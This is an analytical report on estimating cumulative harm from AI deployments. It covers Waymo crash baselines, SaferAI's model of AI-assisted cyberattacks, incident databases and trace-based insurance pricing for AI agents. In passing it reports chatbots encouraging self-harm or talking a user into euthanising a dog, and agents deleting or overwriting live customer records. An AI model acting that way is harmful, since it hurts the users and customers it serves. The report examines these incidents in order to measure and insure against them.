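Agents' performance records may help insurers price ordinary failures, but to price shared failures, insurers need to know which customers depend on the same systems. Trout and colleagues recommend tracking what share of agents rely on the same model providers, cloud companies, tools and data sources. They say nobody does this systematically.

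## Comparing scenarios with and without AI

A comparison of losses with and without AI is fair only if the two scenarios differ in nothing except the use of AI.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Both scenarios have to cover the same work. Suppose the retailer gives its refund agent 80,000 simple requests a year and leaves 20,000 difficult ones to its staff. When staff handled all the requests, they got 0.2% of the simple ones and 3% of the difficult ones wrong, or 0.76% overall. The agent gets 0.5% of the simple ones wrong, so using it raises the number of wrong refunds from 760 a year to 1,000. Comparing the agent's 0.5% with the staff's 0.76% would wrongly suggest an improvement, because the staff's rate includes the difficult requests.

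Both scenarios also have to cover the same period, and it has to be long enough to include the losses that matter. A three-month pilot would have a 99% chance of missing the refund agent's $2 million loss, which has a 3% chance of happening each year. Other harms build up slowly, such as the loss of skill that Hatmi assumes when employees rely on AI.

The comparison also depends on whose losses are counted. If the agent wrongly refuses $40 refunds to 1,000 customers, the retailer gains $40,000 and its customers lose the same amount. In the retailer's accounts, this would look like an advantage of AI. An analyst who counts customers' losses with AI also has to count them without AI, including the valid refunds that staff used to refuse.

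The baseline is often the hardest choice. The retailer could compare the agent with its present staff, better-trained staff, simpler software or no chat service. Comparing it with present staff shows what would change if the agent replaced them now, while a comparison with better-trained staff shows whether the retailer should spend the money on training instead.

Subtracting the expected loss without AI from the expected loss with AI gives the expected added harm, but subtracting one tail metric from the other generally doesn't give the tail metric of the added harm. Suppose human error has a 1% annual chance of causing a $1 billion loss, and AI would prevent those errors but bring its own 1% chance of a $1 billion loss. The 99% expected shortfall is $1 billion in both scenarios, so the difference is zero. Yet in about 1% of years, the loss would be $1 billion larger than it would have been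 without AI, perhaps for people who were never at risk before.

### When harm per task falls and total harm rises

AI often changes how many tasks people do. If they do more, total harm can rise even when harm per task falls. For example, if AI cuts harm per task by 80%, total harm still rises once people do more than five times as many tasks.

Holding the number of tasks fixed shows whether AI does the work more safely. A benchmark of cumulative risk is meant to measure how deploying AI changes total harm, which requires letting the number of tasks change. Both comparisons are worth reporting because the extra tasks may bring benefits that justify some extra harm.

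Total crashes can easily rise while the crash rate falls. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that crashes involving Waymo's driverless taxis tripled in Los Angeles as the fleet grew. Crashes per mile fell, and most were minor. A city needs the total to plan its ambulance service, but a passenger choosing between Waymo and a human driver needs to know the rate.

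### Perrier's simulated delivery business

Perrier compares three scenarios for an invented delivery business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them each day. The scenarios are no AI, AI in one of these stages, and AI in all three.

Few companies have long records of AI failures, so Perrier borrows loss distributions from similar processes and calls them *lookalike distributions*. One method starts with the distribution for ordinary machinery and adds a small probability ε of an extreme failure:

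F_AI(t) = (1 − ε) F_machine(t) + ε F_extreme(t),

where F(t) is the probability that a task takes no longer than t. Experts choose ε and the shape of the extreme part, and adjust both as data arrive. The other method starts with the distribution for the process that AI replaces, refits it to new data, and uses a statistical test to check whether the curve still matches.

Such a test can take a long time to detect rare failures. Perrier suggests two options. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the curve and the data. A 2% chance of extreme failure moves the curve by at most 0.02, and the test's usual cut-off falls to 0.02 only after about 4,600 observations, which takes more than 12 years at one observation a day. The Anderson–Darling test gives more weight to the tails. A manager would notice a single disastrous day without either test.

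Perrier also suggests asking a language model for synthetic results when no data exist. The sample prompt describes the AI forecaster as "accurate most of the time but occasionally produces large outliers", so the model's answers would largely repeat the assumption they are meant to check.

These are the distributions in the simulation:

| Stage | Without AI | With AI, usually | With AI, in rare failures |
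|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast error, in percent | Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 15 | Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 10 | Log-normal, mean 3.74 |
| Picking time | Gamma, mean 10 | Gamma, mean 8 | Pareto |
| Delivery time | Log-normal, mean 3.1 | Log-normal, mean 2.4 | Weibull |

The probability of a rare failure is about 2% for forecasting and 2% for picking. Perrier does not give a probability for delivery. In the partial-AI scenario, only picking uses AI.

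One version of the simulation links the three stages with a Gaussian copula, which leaves each stage's distribution unchanged. The other uses a *Markov chain*, in which the business moves between normal operation, minor failure and major failure, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Adding AI makes minor failures less likely but introduces a small chance of moving directly to major failure.

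The copula version gave these results, in units that Perrier describes as total cost or time:

| Metric | No AI | Partial AI | Full AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12.97 | 10.86 | 11.83 |
| Probability of exceeding 30 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 95% quantile | 42.84 | 37.78 | 30.58 |
| 95% expected shortfall | 50.45 | 44.82 | 63.09 |

The Markov version gave these:

| Metric | No AI | Partial AI | Full AI |
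|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 39.57 | 40.36 | 43.94 |
| Probability of exceeding 100 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 95% quantile | 91.44 | 127.64 | 166.60 |
| 95% expected shortfall | 129.83 | 165.64 | 210.77 |

In the copula version, full AI ranks best by exceedance probability and the 95% quantile, but worst by expected shortfall. In the Markov version, it ranks worst on every metric. Partial AI ranks above no AI on all four metrics in the copula version and below it on all four in the Markov version, so for that pair the choice of model matters more than the choice of metric.

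### Problems with the simulation

The copula version calculates each day's total by adding the forecast error, a percentage, to two durations. Without AI, the three stages have means of 0, 10 and 3.1, which sum to 13.1, close to the reported 12.97. The forecast error keeps its sign, so a 30% error adds 30 to the day's total or subtracts 30, depending on its direction. By a rough calculation, about a fifth of the days without AI end with a negative total. Perrier writes that both too much stock and too little can slow picking, but in the copula version errors in one direction slow picking and errors in the other speed it up.

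Most of the variation in the total also comes from forecast error, so the 95% quantile for full AI is low mainly because the standard deviation of that error falls from 15 to 10. A better model would convert the size of each error into a cost or a delay before adding it to the total.

The "extreme" forecast errors are usually smaller than the AI forecaster's ordinary errors. They average 3.74, while ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 10 and an average size of about 8.

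The high expected shortfall for full AI must then come from failures in picking or delivery, but Perrier does not report how large those failures are. The paper gives no values for the Pareto exponent, the Weibull parameters, the copula's correlations or the Markov chain's probabilities, and the link to the code is redacted.

With full AI, the stated parts of the distributions account for a mean of about 10.3 a day, and the other failures account for the rest of the reported mean, roughly 1.5 a day. If those failures all fall in the worst 5% of days, they account for about 30 of the expected shortfall of 63.09. Without them, full AI would probably rank best on that metric too.

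With partial AI, the same calculation gives 10.9 before any picking failures, and the reported mean is 10.86, so picking failures seem to add almost nothing. Perhaps delivery failures cause the whole effect, or a few enormous picking failures may have occurred in one simulation and not in the other, which can easily happen when a Pareto distribution has a low exponent. If the exponent is 1 or less, the true expected shortfall is infinite and 63.09 depends on which values happened to be sampled.

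Without AI, the Markov mean is three times the copula mean, so the two versions must differ in the losses themselves as well as in how they link the stages. To test the effect of dependence alone, Perrier would have to keep each stage's losses fixed and change only the links between them.

Perrier concludes that using AI typically lowers the mean but makes the tail heavier. Only one of the four AI results, full AI in the copula version, fits this conclusion. Both AI scenarios in the Markov version raise the mean, and partial AI in the copula version has a lower expected shortfall, a measure of the tail, than the scenario without AI.

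The example is invented, so it provides no evidence about whether AI makes delivery businesses safer. It still shows that a decision-maker could reverse the ranking by choosing another metric or model that might seem reasonable.

### Driverless cars, where both sides have records

Analysts can count driverless cars' crashes and miles instead of assuming them, but they can do this properly only for Waymo. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, explains that Waymo publishes the miles it drives without a human driver and other companies do not.

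Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes with those expected from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas:

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
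| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The counts follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals assume that crashes are independent and that the human rate is known exactly. The second assumption is nearly correct because human drivers cover billions of miles. The figure for serious injuries is the least certain, because Waymo identifies them from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it cannot get the report. Two additional serious-injury crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

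Waymo uses the same methods as its peer-reviewed research. Its latest peer-reviewed study of crashes by type, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles. The study found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

IIHS researchers independently reached a similar conclusion in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint submitted to a journal. They studied 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's rate of crashes that people would normally report to the police was 68% lower than the human rate (95% interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower (68% to 89%).

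Waymo also does better than human drivers on insurance claims. A peer-reviewed study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re found 76% fewer property-damage claims over 3.8 million miles and no bodily-injury claims. A later study of 25 million miles, which Waymo lists as still under peer review, found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims. Compared only with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Waymo's summary gives no intervals but describes all four differences as statistically significant. Liability claims cover fewer events than crash counts, which include crashes that were entirely another driver's fault.

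### How the choice of baseline changes the result

During the period that Teoh and colleagues studied, operators of driverless cars had to report almost any contact, whereas people often don't report crashes, even ones that injure someone. The researchers therefore read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They kept 64 driverless Waymo crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. If they had kept all 372 of Waymo's driverless incidents on public roads, its rate would have been about 7.4 per million miles, which is 83% higher than the human rate instead of 68% lower.

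The area matters almost as much. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human baseline of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use an IIHS baseline of 1.27. Waymo adjusts for injuries that people don't report and gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most. The IIHS baseline has no such adjustments and covers a different period and the wider urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 90% below the higher baseline but only 47% below the lower one. The second comparison would be unfair, because Waymo's count includes minor injuries that people might never report, but it shows how much the estimated reduction can depend on the baseline.

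Both comparisons also leave out freeways, so they don't measure how safely Waymo drives there. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* gives separate human crash rates for freeways and surface streets, so Waymo's freeway crash rate could be compared with the human one once Waymo has driven enough freeway miles.

An analyst also has to count crashes the same way in the scenarios with and without AI. Nationally, there were 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because many crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo counts its own crashed vehicles, so it compares its rate with the 3.3 figure. But adding up crashed vehicles to estimate society's total harm would count a two-car crash twice.

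All these baselines use average human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. They are right for testing whether Waymo improves on present traffic, but they cannot show whether Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person. Waymo notes that nobody has mileage data for such drivers.

### Empty cars and misleading tow trucks

A driverless car can travel with nobody inside, which leaves fewer people to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that someone was hurt in 28% of 167 driverless crashes, compared with 66% of crashes of human-driven cars. When the driverless car had passengers, the share was 44%. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap, although trips with passengers may also differ in route, time and speed.

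That result is about how often a crash injures someone, not how often cars crash. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and its reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injury crashes, so empty cars probably don't explain most of its advantage per mile.

Empty miles matter more if the comparison holds passenger miles fixed. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, each passenger mile would require two vehicle miles. A 68% reduction in crashes per vehicle mile would then be a 36% reduction per passenger mile, compared with people who drive themselves and have no empty miles. Nobody outside Waymo can calculate the actual reduction properly, because the company does not publish its miles with and without passengers.

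Tows can indicate different things in the two scenarios. After a human crash, a tow usually indicates serious damage, but a robotaxi operator may tow a car simply because it can no longer drive itself. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. When Jang treated any tow as a sign of severity, backing crashes made up 10.3 times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no backing crashes remained.

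### Whether Waymo reduces total crashes

The estimate that Waymo had 841 fewer injury crashes assumes that people would otherwise have driven all 271.3 million miles themselves. If they would have driven only half of those miles, they would have caused about 512 injury crashes, and the reduction would be 329. Waymo's 183 injury crashes are about 18% of the 1,024 expected from human drivers over the full distance, so total injury crashes fall only if more than about 18% of Waymo's miles replace average human driving.

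How much traffic can grow before Waymo causes a net increase in crashes depends on how much human driving it replaces. Waymo is therefore mistaken when it argues that, with crashes down by more than 80%, it would have to increase overall traffic by more than 80% to cause a net increase. At exactly 80% fewer crashes per mile, total crashes stay the same when Waymo drives five miles for every human mile it replaces. Crashes would start to rise after traffic had grown by 4% if Waymo replaced 1% of human driving, and after it had grown by 400% if Waymo replaced all of it.

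Far more than 18% of Waymo's miles probably replace human driving, since many passengers would otherwise have taken a taxi or their own car. But this is a guess about what people would have done, which crash records cannot confirm. Teoh and colleagues also warn that added traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit.

### Outcomes that are still too rare

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes in 50 million miles. They would have expected about 1.1 at the human rate, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would still have had a 33% chance of having none.

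At that rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes over the full 271.3 million miles. Waymo would need to have had at most one to show a clear difference. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately and considers its mileage too low for a statistical comparison. Any fatal crashes are included in its three crashes with serious injury or death, but a large reduction in that combined category does not show an equally large reduction in deaths.

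As Waymo's mileage has grown, some outcomes have become common enough to compare with human driving. Teoh and colleagues had only three cyclist crashes to work with, so Waymo's rate could have been anywhere from 62% lower to 269% higher than the human rate. Waymo's longer record has nine crashes that injured cyclists, compared with 65 expected at the human rate.

More miles do much less to reduce uncertainty about failures that affect the whole fleet. If a faulty software update made thousands of cars crash on one day, the crashes would not be independent, and the intervals above would be far too narrow. Exposure would need to be measured in updates or years of operation. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020. Even six years without a fleet-wide failure would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with an annual probability as high as 39%.

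## Estimating losses when data are scarce

Few AI systems have a record as long as Waymo's, so analysts usually have to estimate losses from weaker evidence. Perrier borrowed loss distributions from similar processes, but experts, public incident reports and insurers can also help. A loss distribution needs estimates of how often harm occurs (frequency), how much it usually costs (severity) and how much it costs in the rare worst cases (the tail). No source covers all three well:

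| Source | Frequency | Severity | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert judgement | Yes, even for AI systems that do not exist yet | Yes, but experts disagree widely | Only if the questions ask about it |
| Incident databases | A minimum count, but no rate | Some reported costs | A few examples |
| Insurance | Yes, once there are enough claims | Yes, for covered losses | Only up to the policy limit |

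### SaferAI's model of AI-enabled cyberattacks

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probability estimates from experts. SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management, applied it to cyberattacks in December 2025. Its model, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimates how much AI adds to the expected annual damage. The method has six steps:

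1. Choose the scenarios. SaferAI chose nine, each with one kind of attacker, target and method. They range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.
2. Break each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attacks each one makes in a year, the probability that an attack succeeds, and the damage from a success. Split the probability into stages, such as breaking into a network and moving between its machines, which must all succeed.
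3. Estimate every factor for attackers who get no useful help from AI, using past data and case studies.
4. Choose benchmarks that measure relevant AI skills. SaferAI used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws.
5. Ask experts what value each factor would take if attackers had an AI system that could solve the benchmark's tasks up to a stated difficulty.
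6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo sampling, which means drawing random values for the factors many times and calculating the total each time.

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They considered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Each expert had to give 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI skill. Each estimate included the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay in that range. The experts first answered alone, then discussed their reasons in a workshop and answered again.

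This takes weeks or months, so SaferAI used simulated experts for the other eight scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds and gave one round of estimates. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

For the last step, the researchers turned each range into a curve. Probabilities got a beta distribution, which lies between 0 and 1. Quantities such as damage got a PERT distribution, which has a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b. Its mean is

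(a + 4m + b) / 6.

In each draw, the computer picked one expert at random and took the value of every factor from that expert's curves, so the estimates of an expert who was pessimistic about everything were combined with each other.

### How much AI added

With the best AI of late 2025, expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose further when the researchers assumed an AI system that could solve every benchmark task. Amateur phishing had the largest increase with late-2025 AI, although neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people. The main factor behind the increases varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attacks per attacker.

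Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall came from how they expressed uncertainty, because their ranges for attackers with AI were often narrower and more symmetric than the ranges for attackers without it.

Suppose the most likely ransom without AI is $1 million, in a range from zero to $20 million, and the mean is $4 million. A simulated expert then says that AI raises the most likely ransom to $1.5 million, in a range from $0.5 million to $3 million. The mean falls by 60%, to about $1.6 million, even though the most likely ransom has risen by half.

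### Where the experts disagreed

The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This may be partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no fixed upper limit.

Some experts were also poor judges of their own uncertainty. An expert whose answer is far from everyone else's should usually give a wider range. The correlation between an expert's distance from the group average and the width of their range averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert gave the same estimate for a factor at every level of AI skill.

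For the ransomware scenario, the researchers also compared the human and simulated experts. The simulated estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Such gaps compound because the model multiplies its factors. If the number of attackers, the attacks per attacker and the damage per success were all 70% lower, the total would be

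0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%

of the human estimate. The actual gap was smaller than that, but the human experts' estimates still implied increases in total damage that could be more than ten times as large.

The researchers acknowledge that the totals for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low, and they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The human estimates could also be wrong, and there are no records of actual losses to check them against.

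### Losses beyond what the experts imagined

A PERT distribution has an upper limit, so a simulation that draws from it never produces a higher value. SaferAI sets this limit by fitting the distribution to an expert's range, so the limit can be somewhat above the highest value the expert named.

Suppose an expert thinks that successful attacks most likely cost $500,000 on average, and the fitted curve runs from zero to $5 million, with a mean of about $1.2 million. If one successful attack in 1,000 spreads out of control and costs $10 billion, those attacks alone add $10 million to the true average. That is twice the curve's upper limit, so even a billion draws from the curve would not reach it.

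SaferAI's researchers expect the damage per attack to have a heavy tail, and they recommend modelling the tail separately. One way is to ask experts directly about rare cases. If they say that one attack in 100 costs more than $10 million and one in 1,000 costs more than $50 million, a Pareto distribution through those two points has a tail exponent of about 1.4. Attacks above $10 million then add about $330,000 to the average cost of an attack. If the experts' second figure is $80 million instead, the exponent is about 1.1 and these attacks add about $1 million. The result is still very sensitive to the experts' answers, but it includes the tail.

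### Uncertainty about the average and variation between years

Another problem is that the 95th percentile of expert opinion about the expected annual loss is different from the 95th percentile of the annual loss itself. The percentile of opinion depends on how much experts disagree or are unsure. The percentile of the loss also depends on chance, because one year can be much worse than another even if everyone knows the true average.

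Suppose a successful attack on a power grid would cost $100 million and could happen at most once a year. Half the experts put the annual probability at 1%, which implies an expected annual loss of $1 million. The other half put it at 3%, which implies $3 million. If we give both groups equal weight, the annual probability is 2%.

| | Opinion about the expected annual loss | Annual loss |
|---|---|---|
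| Average | $2 million | $2 million |
| 95% quantile | $3 million | $0 |
| 99% quantile | $3 million | $100 million |
| 95% expected shortfall | $3 million | $40 million |

The tail metrics differ even though the averages match. A company that used $3 million as its estimate of a one-in-100-year loss would hold far too little in reserve.

SaferAI's model produces the first kind of distribution. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, explains that all the randomness in the simulation represents uncertainty about the factors, not variation in outcomes. Yet the abstract suggests that the method can support claims of the form "X% probability of >$Y in annual cyber damages", which would require the second kind. The introduction gives a better example, 90% confidence that the *expected* annual damage will exceed $1 billion.

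An analyst can use a two-level simulation to estimate the distribution of annual losses. The outer level draws a value for each factor, as SaferAI does. The inner level then simulates a year, randomly drawing which attacks succeed and the loss from each one. SaferAI left out the inner level to keep the method simple.

Leaving out the inner level matters less for frequent attacks. The factors in the ransomware calculation discussed under expected loss imply 2,000 attacks a year and 128 successes. If the attacks are independent and the successful ones cost about the same, the standard deviation of the annual total due to chance is only about 9% of its mean, which is small compared with the disagreement among experts. For rare attacks on infrastructure, or if a few attacks cause most of the damage, leaving out the inner level can greatly understate losses in the worst years.

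### Asking experts for the total

It might be better to describe a new AI system to experts and ask them directly how much damage it would cause in a year. They could then allow for effects that SaferAI's detailed model leaves out. For example, if attacks become more profitable, more criminals will attempt them, and if losses grow, companies will spend more on defence. The model does not link the number of attackers to their chance of success, and it keeps defences fixed.

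Publishing only the detailed model's total can also hide disagreement. If experts agree on every factor but not on the total, at least some of them must disagree with how the model combines the factors.

The main argument for the detailed model is that narrow questions are easier to answer. Experts who estimate only the total may each have a different kind of attack in mind, and nobody can tell whether they disagree about the facts or are answering different questions. With the detailed model, readers can also see which factors contribute most to the total and replace any number they reject. But SaferAI's researchers accept that too much detail can reduce accuracy. An expert may know how often attackers get into a network without knowing how they do it.

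The researchers also tested whether a reviewer would notice bad inputs. They altered three of the 12 probabilities in one scenario, along with the reasons given for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. For the stage in which attackers run their own code on the victim's machines, they had raised the estimate from 50% to 85%, and the reviewer suggested 60%. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because there was only one reviewer, who knew that some values might be false.

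Asking the same experts both kinds of question would be a useful check. If their direct estimate of the total were ten times the model's, the model might be missing something important, or the experts might not have thought through the steps. Finding out which would probably be more informative than averaging the two estimates.

### What incident databases count

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents at the time of the study, while the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor had 9,218. The OECD also listed 5,312 "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to harm.

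The databases differ partly because they define and collect incidents differently. The AI Incident Database includes alleged harms and near misses. People submit reports, and human editors decide which ones describe the same incident. The OECD uses language models to sort news articles and groups articles only within a four-day window, so a story that newspapers return to months later may appear as a new incident.

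Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. In the OECD data for 2025 they found 77 matching entries, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for that year, which they judged to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Nearly all of these harms came from two entries about large numbers of users or chatbots. Counting entries could therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate the number of harms.

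Incident databases also tend to miss harm that builds up slowly. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, analysed 499 incidents from two databases, which define an incident as a single event. They point out that such databases are therefore unlikely to include gradual harms, such as a loss of critical thinking. The study's severity data also need care, because the researchers assumed the worst plausible outcome when a report didn't make clear whether anyone had been harmed. For example, when a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, they treated the decision as a mistake.

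### Counts without denominators

The number of reported incidents can rise because AI has become more dangerous, people use it more, or journalists pay it more attention. To separate the first two causes, an analyst has to divide the number of harms by exposure, which incident databases do not record.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to do this for the chatbot example. They estimated how many conversations American users had with chatbots about suicide or self-harm, and in how many of them the chatbot responded badly:

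| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | Down by 44% |

Mengesha and colleagues estimated that total harm rose even though the average conversation became safer, but this result is quite uncertain. When they allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, this pattern appeared in 59% of simulations. Harm per conversation rose in 10%, and the trends were too weak to classify in the remaining 32%.

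These estimates hardly depend on the incident databases. The researchers took OpenAI's figures for how often its models responded badly and applied them to every company's chatbots, so the falling share in the last row only reflects OpenAI's figures. The estimated number of bad responses is probably too high, because OpenAI measured its models on especially challenging conversations.

### Reports that never arrive or arrive late

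For an incident to enter a database, somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, keep a record and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the incident has to fit its definition. If half of the incidents that reach each of these six stages pass it, the database will contain one in 64. If that share rises to 60%, it will contain about one in 21, so the recorded number triples without any change in the harm.

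The incidents that are reported are also unrepresentative. A chatbot's shocking answer to an American user can easily become news. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring system that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. It may be that none of the victims know what happened, and any who do may be unable to afford a lawyer.

Reporting delays make recent months look safer than they were. Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer's records in July, but the company that runs it doesn't discover and report the deletion until September. Anyone who counts July's incidents in August will miss it.

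Analysts can correct for reporting delays if they know how quickly reports usually arrive. If a database normally receives 40% of its reports about a given month's incidents within two months, 20 reports at that point suggest a final total of about 50. The correction works only while delays stay roughly the same, and it cannot account for incidents that nobody reports.

### Pricing an agent's recorded actions

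Insurers usually estimate frequency and severity from past claims, but no such claims history exists yet for AI agents. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose using an agent's *trace* instead, which is the log of its actions during a task. Their method has four steps:

1. Score each action for how much it could affect, how uncertain the agent is, how early it comes in the task, and how clearly someone could attribute a loss to it. Multiply the weighted total by a score for irreversibility. Reading a file scores zero because there is nothing to undo.
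2. Combine the scores into one figure, R, giving 60% of the weight to the average action and 40% to the average of the riskiest ones.
3. Convert R into a probability of loss, p = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − 6R)).
4. Multiply p by the amount the insurer would expect to pay, then add charges for tail risk and administration.

In their example, a coding agent repairs a program that reads dates and then updates a company's live database. Eight of its ten actions only read, test or check something, so they score zero. Editing the program scores 0.081, and overwriting the live records scores 0.621. This gives

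R = 0.6 × 0.070 + 0.4 × 0.621 ≈ 0.290,

and a 22.1% probability of loss. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. The premium is

1.05 × $6,453 + 0.3 × $18,327 + $50 = $12,324,

where $18,327 is the estimated 95% expected shortfall.

That shortfall is too low. The probability of loss is above 5%, so a loss can occur in all of the worst 5% of cases, and the average loss in those cases must be at least $29,200. With a shortfall of $29,200, the premium would be about $15,600.

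The example still shows why the trace is useful. Nearly all the risk comes from one action, and an insurer could require human approval before the agent takes it. The same action in a test database might risk almost nothing, so a flat price for every customer who uses the model would overcharge some and undercharge others.

Xu and colleagues report that pricing from traces cut the average error in a simulated portfolio from $17,700 to $569. This is weak evidence about real agents, because the simulation generated the action scores by adding noise to the true probability of failure. The scores were much less informative on 5,000 real traces from coding agents. Given one trace that ended in failure and one that did not, the failed trace had the riskier score about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

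Pricing ordinary losses accurately would not be enough to keep an insurer solvent either. When Xu and colleagues simulated an insurer that used the same 0.3 weight on expected shortfall, premiums covered claims and administration in only 23.8% of cases. Raising the weight to 1.0 increased this to 79.8%, but fewer customers would buy the insurance.

### What past incidents can tell an insurer

Since there were no claims to learn from, Xu and colleagues compared their categories of loss with 10,037 incidents in the VERIS Community Database, a public collection of security incidents. They placed all but one in at least one category. Exposure of private or secret information was the most common, at 93.1%, and 26.6% of incidents disrupted operations.

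This supports the claim that the list of categories is fairly complete for ordinary security incidents. The researchers make clear that it does not show how often AI agents cause each kind of loss. Most of the incidents need not have involved AI, and the database doesn't record how many systems ran without trouble. The categories also cover physical and environmental incidents, which Xu and colleagues mostly consider outside their method's scope.

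The researchers used a separate set of 31 public cases to check the size of losses. These range from an $812 dispute over Air Canada's chatbot to a cyberattack on the payments company Change Healthcare, which the company projected would cost $2.3 billion. A realistic severity scale therefore has to span at least six orders of magnitude. The cases can't be used to estimate what share of losses falls at the top of that scale, because the researchers chose them to illustrate different sizes of loss.

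Experts also reviewed the method's labels for 300 real traces and left 295 unchanged. But they started from suggested labels, which may have made them more likely to agree, and they judged whether the labels were reasonable, not whether the dollar amounts were right. An insurer would still need actual claims to check whether a task with an estimated expected loss of $6,453 costs that much on average.

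## Checking whether the benchmark is right

A benchmark of cumulative risk can be wrong in several ways. It may measure something other than the harm it names (a validity problem). Its probabilities may be too high or too low (a calibration problem). Or its ranking of two deployments may depend on an assumption that another analyst could reasonably have made differently. Passing one of these checks is little evidence of passing the others. For example, the retailer could forecast its refund losses perfectly and still be wrong to call them "harm to customers".

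### Whether the number measures the harm

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026), the review of 210 benchmarks discussed at the start, describes the usual safety score as a proxy of a proxy. The designers turn a harm into test prompts and then turn the model's answers into a score, and each step weakens the link to the harm.

One benchmark in the review, AIR 2024, reports a refusal rate of 89%. Its automated judge agrees closely with human reviewers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 means perfect agreement. This is good evidence that the judge identifies refusals correctly, but not that refusals reduce harm to people.

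A benchmark can also leave out the harm that matters most. Yu and colleagues found that 81% of the 210 benchmarks test only for risks their designers had defined in advance, and just two test for unforeseen failures.

Banks have a direct test for part of this problem. A bank's risk model usually values positions in a simplified way, which may miss something important. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* therefore requires each trading desk to compare, over 250 days, the daily profit or loss from its risk model with that from a full valuation. A desk passes comfortably if the rank correlation between the two is above 0.80 and the largest gap between their cumulative distributions is below 0.09. If the correlation is below 0.70 or the gap is above 0.12, the desk has to use the regulator's standard method.

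The retailer could similarly put last year's refund records into the benchmark's loss formula and compare the result with its accounts. If the formula gives $60,000 and the accounts show $20,000, the formula is wrong, even if the probabilities are good.

### Counting breaches

Probabilities are calibrated if events with a forecast chance of 5% happen about 5% of the time. An analyst backtests a quantile by counting *breaches*, the periods in which the loss exceeded the forecast quantile. If the 99% quantile is right, about 1% of periods should be breaches.

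The timing of breaches matters as well as their number. *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (Kratz, Lok and McNeil, 2016) explains that breaches should be independent of one another. Five in one week would suggest that the forecaster reacts too slowly when conditions change, even if the total for the year looks normal.

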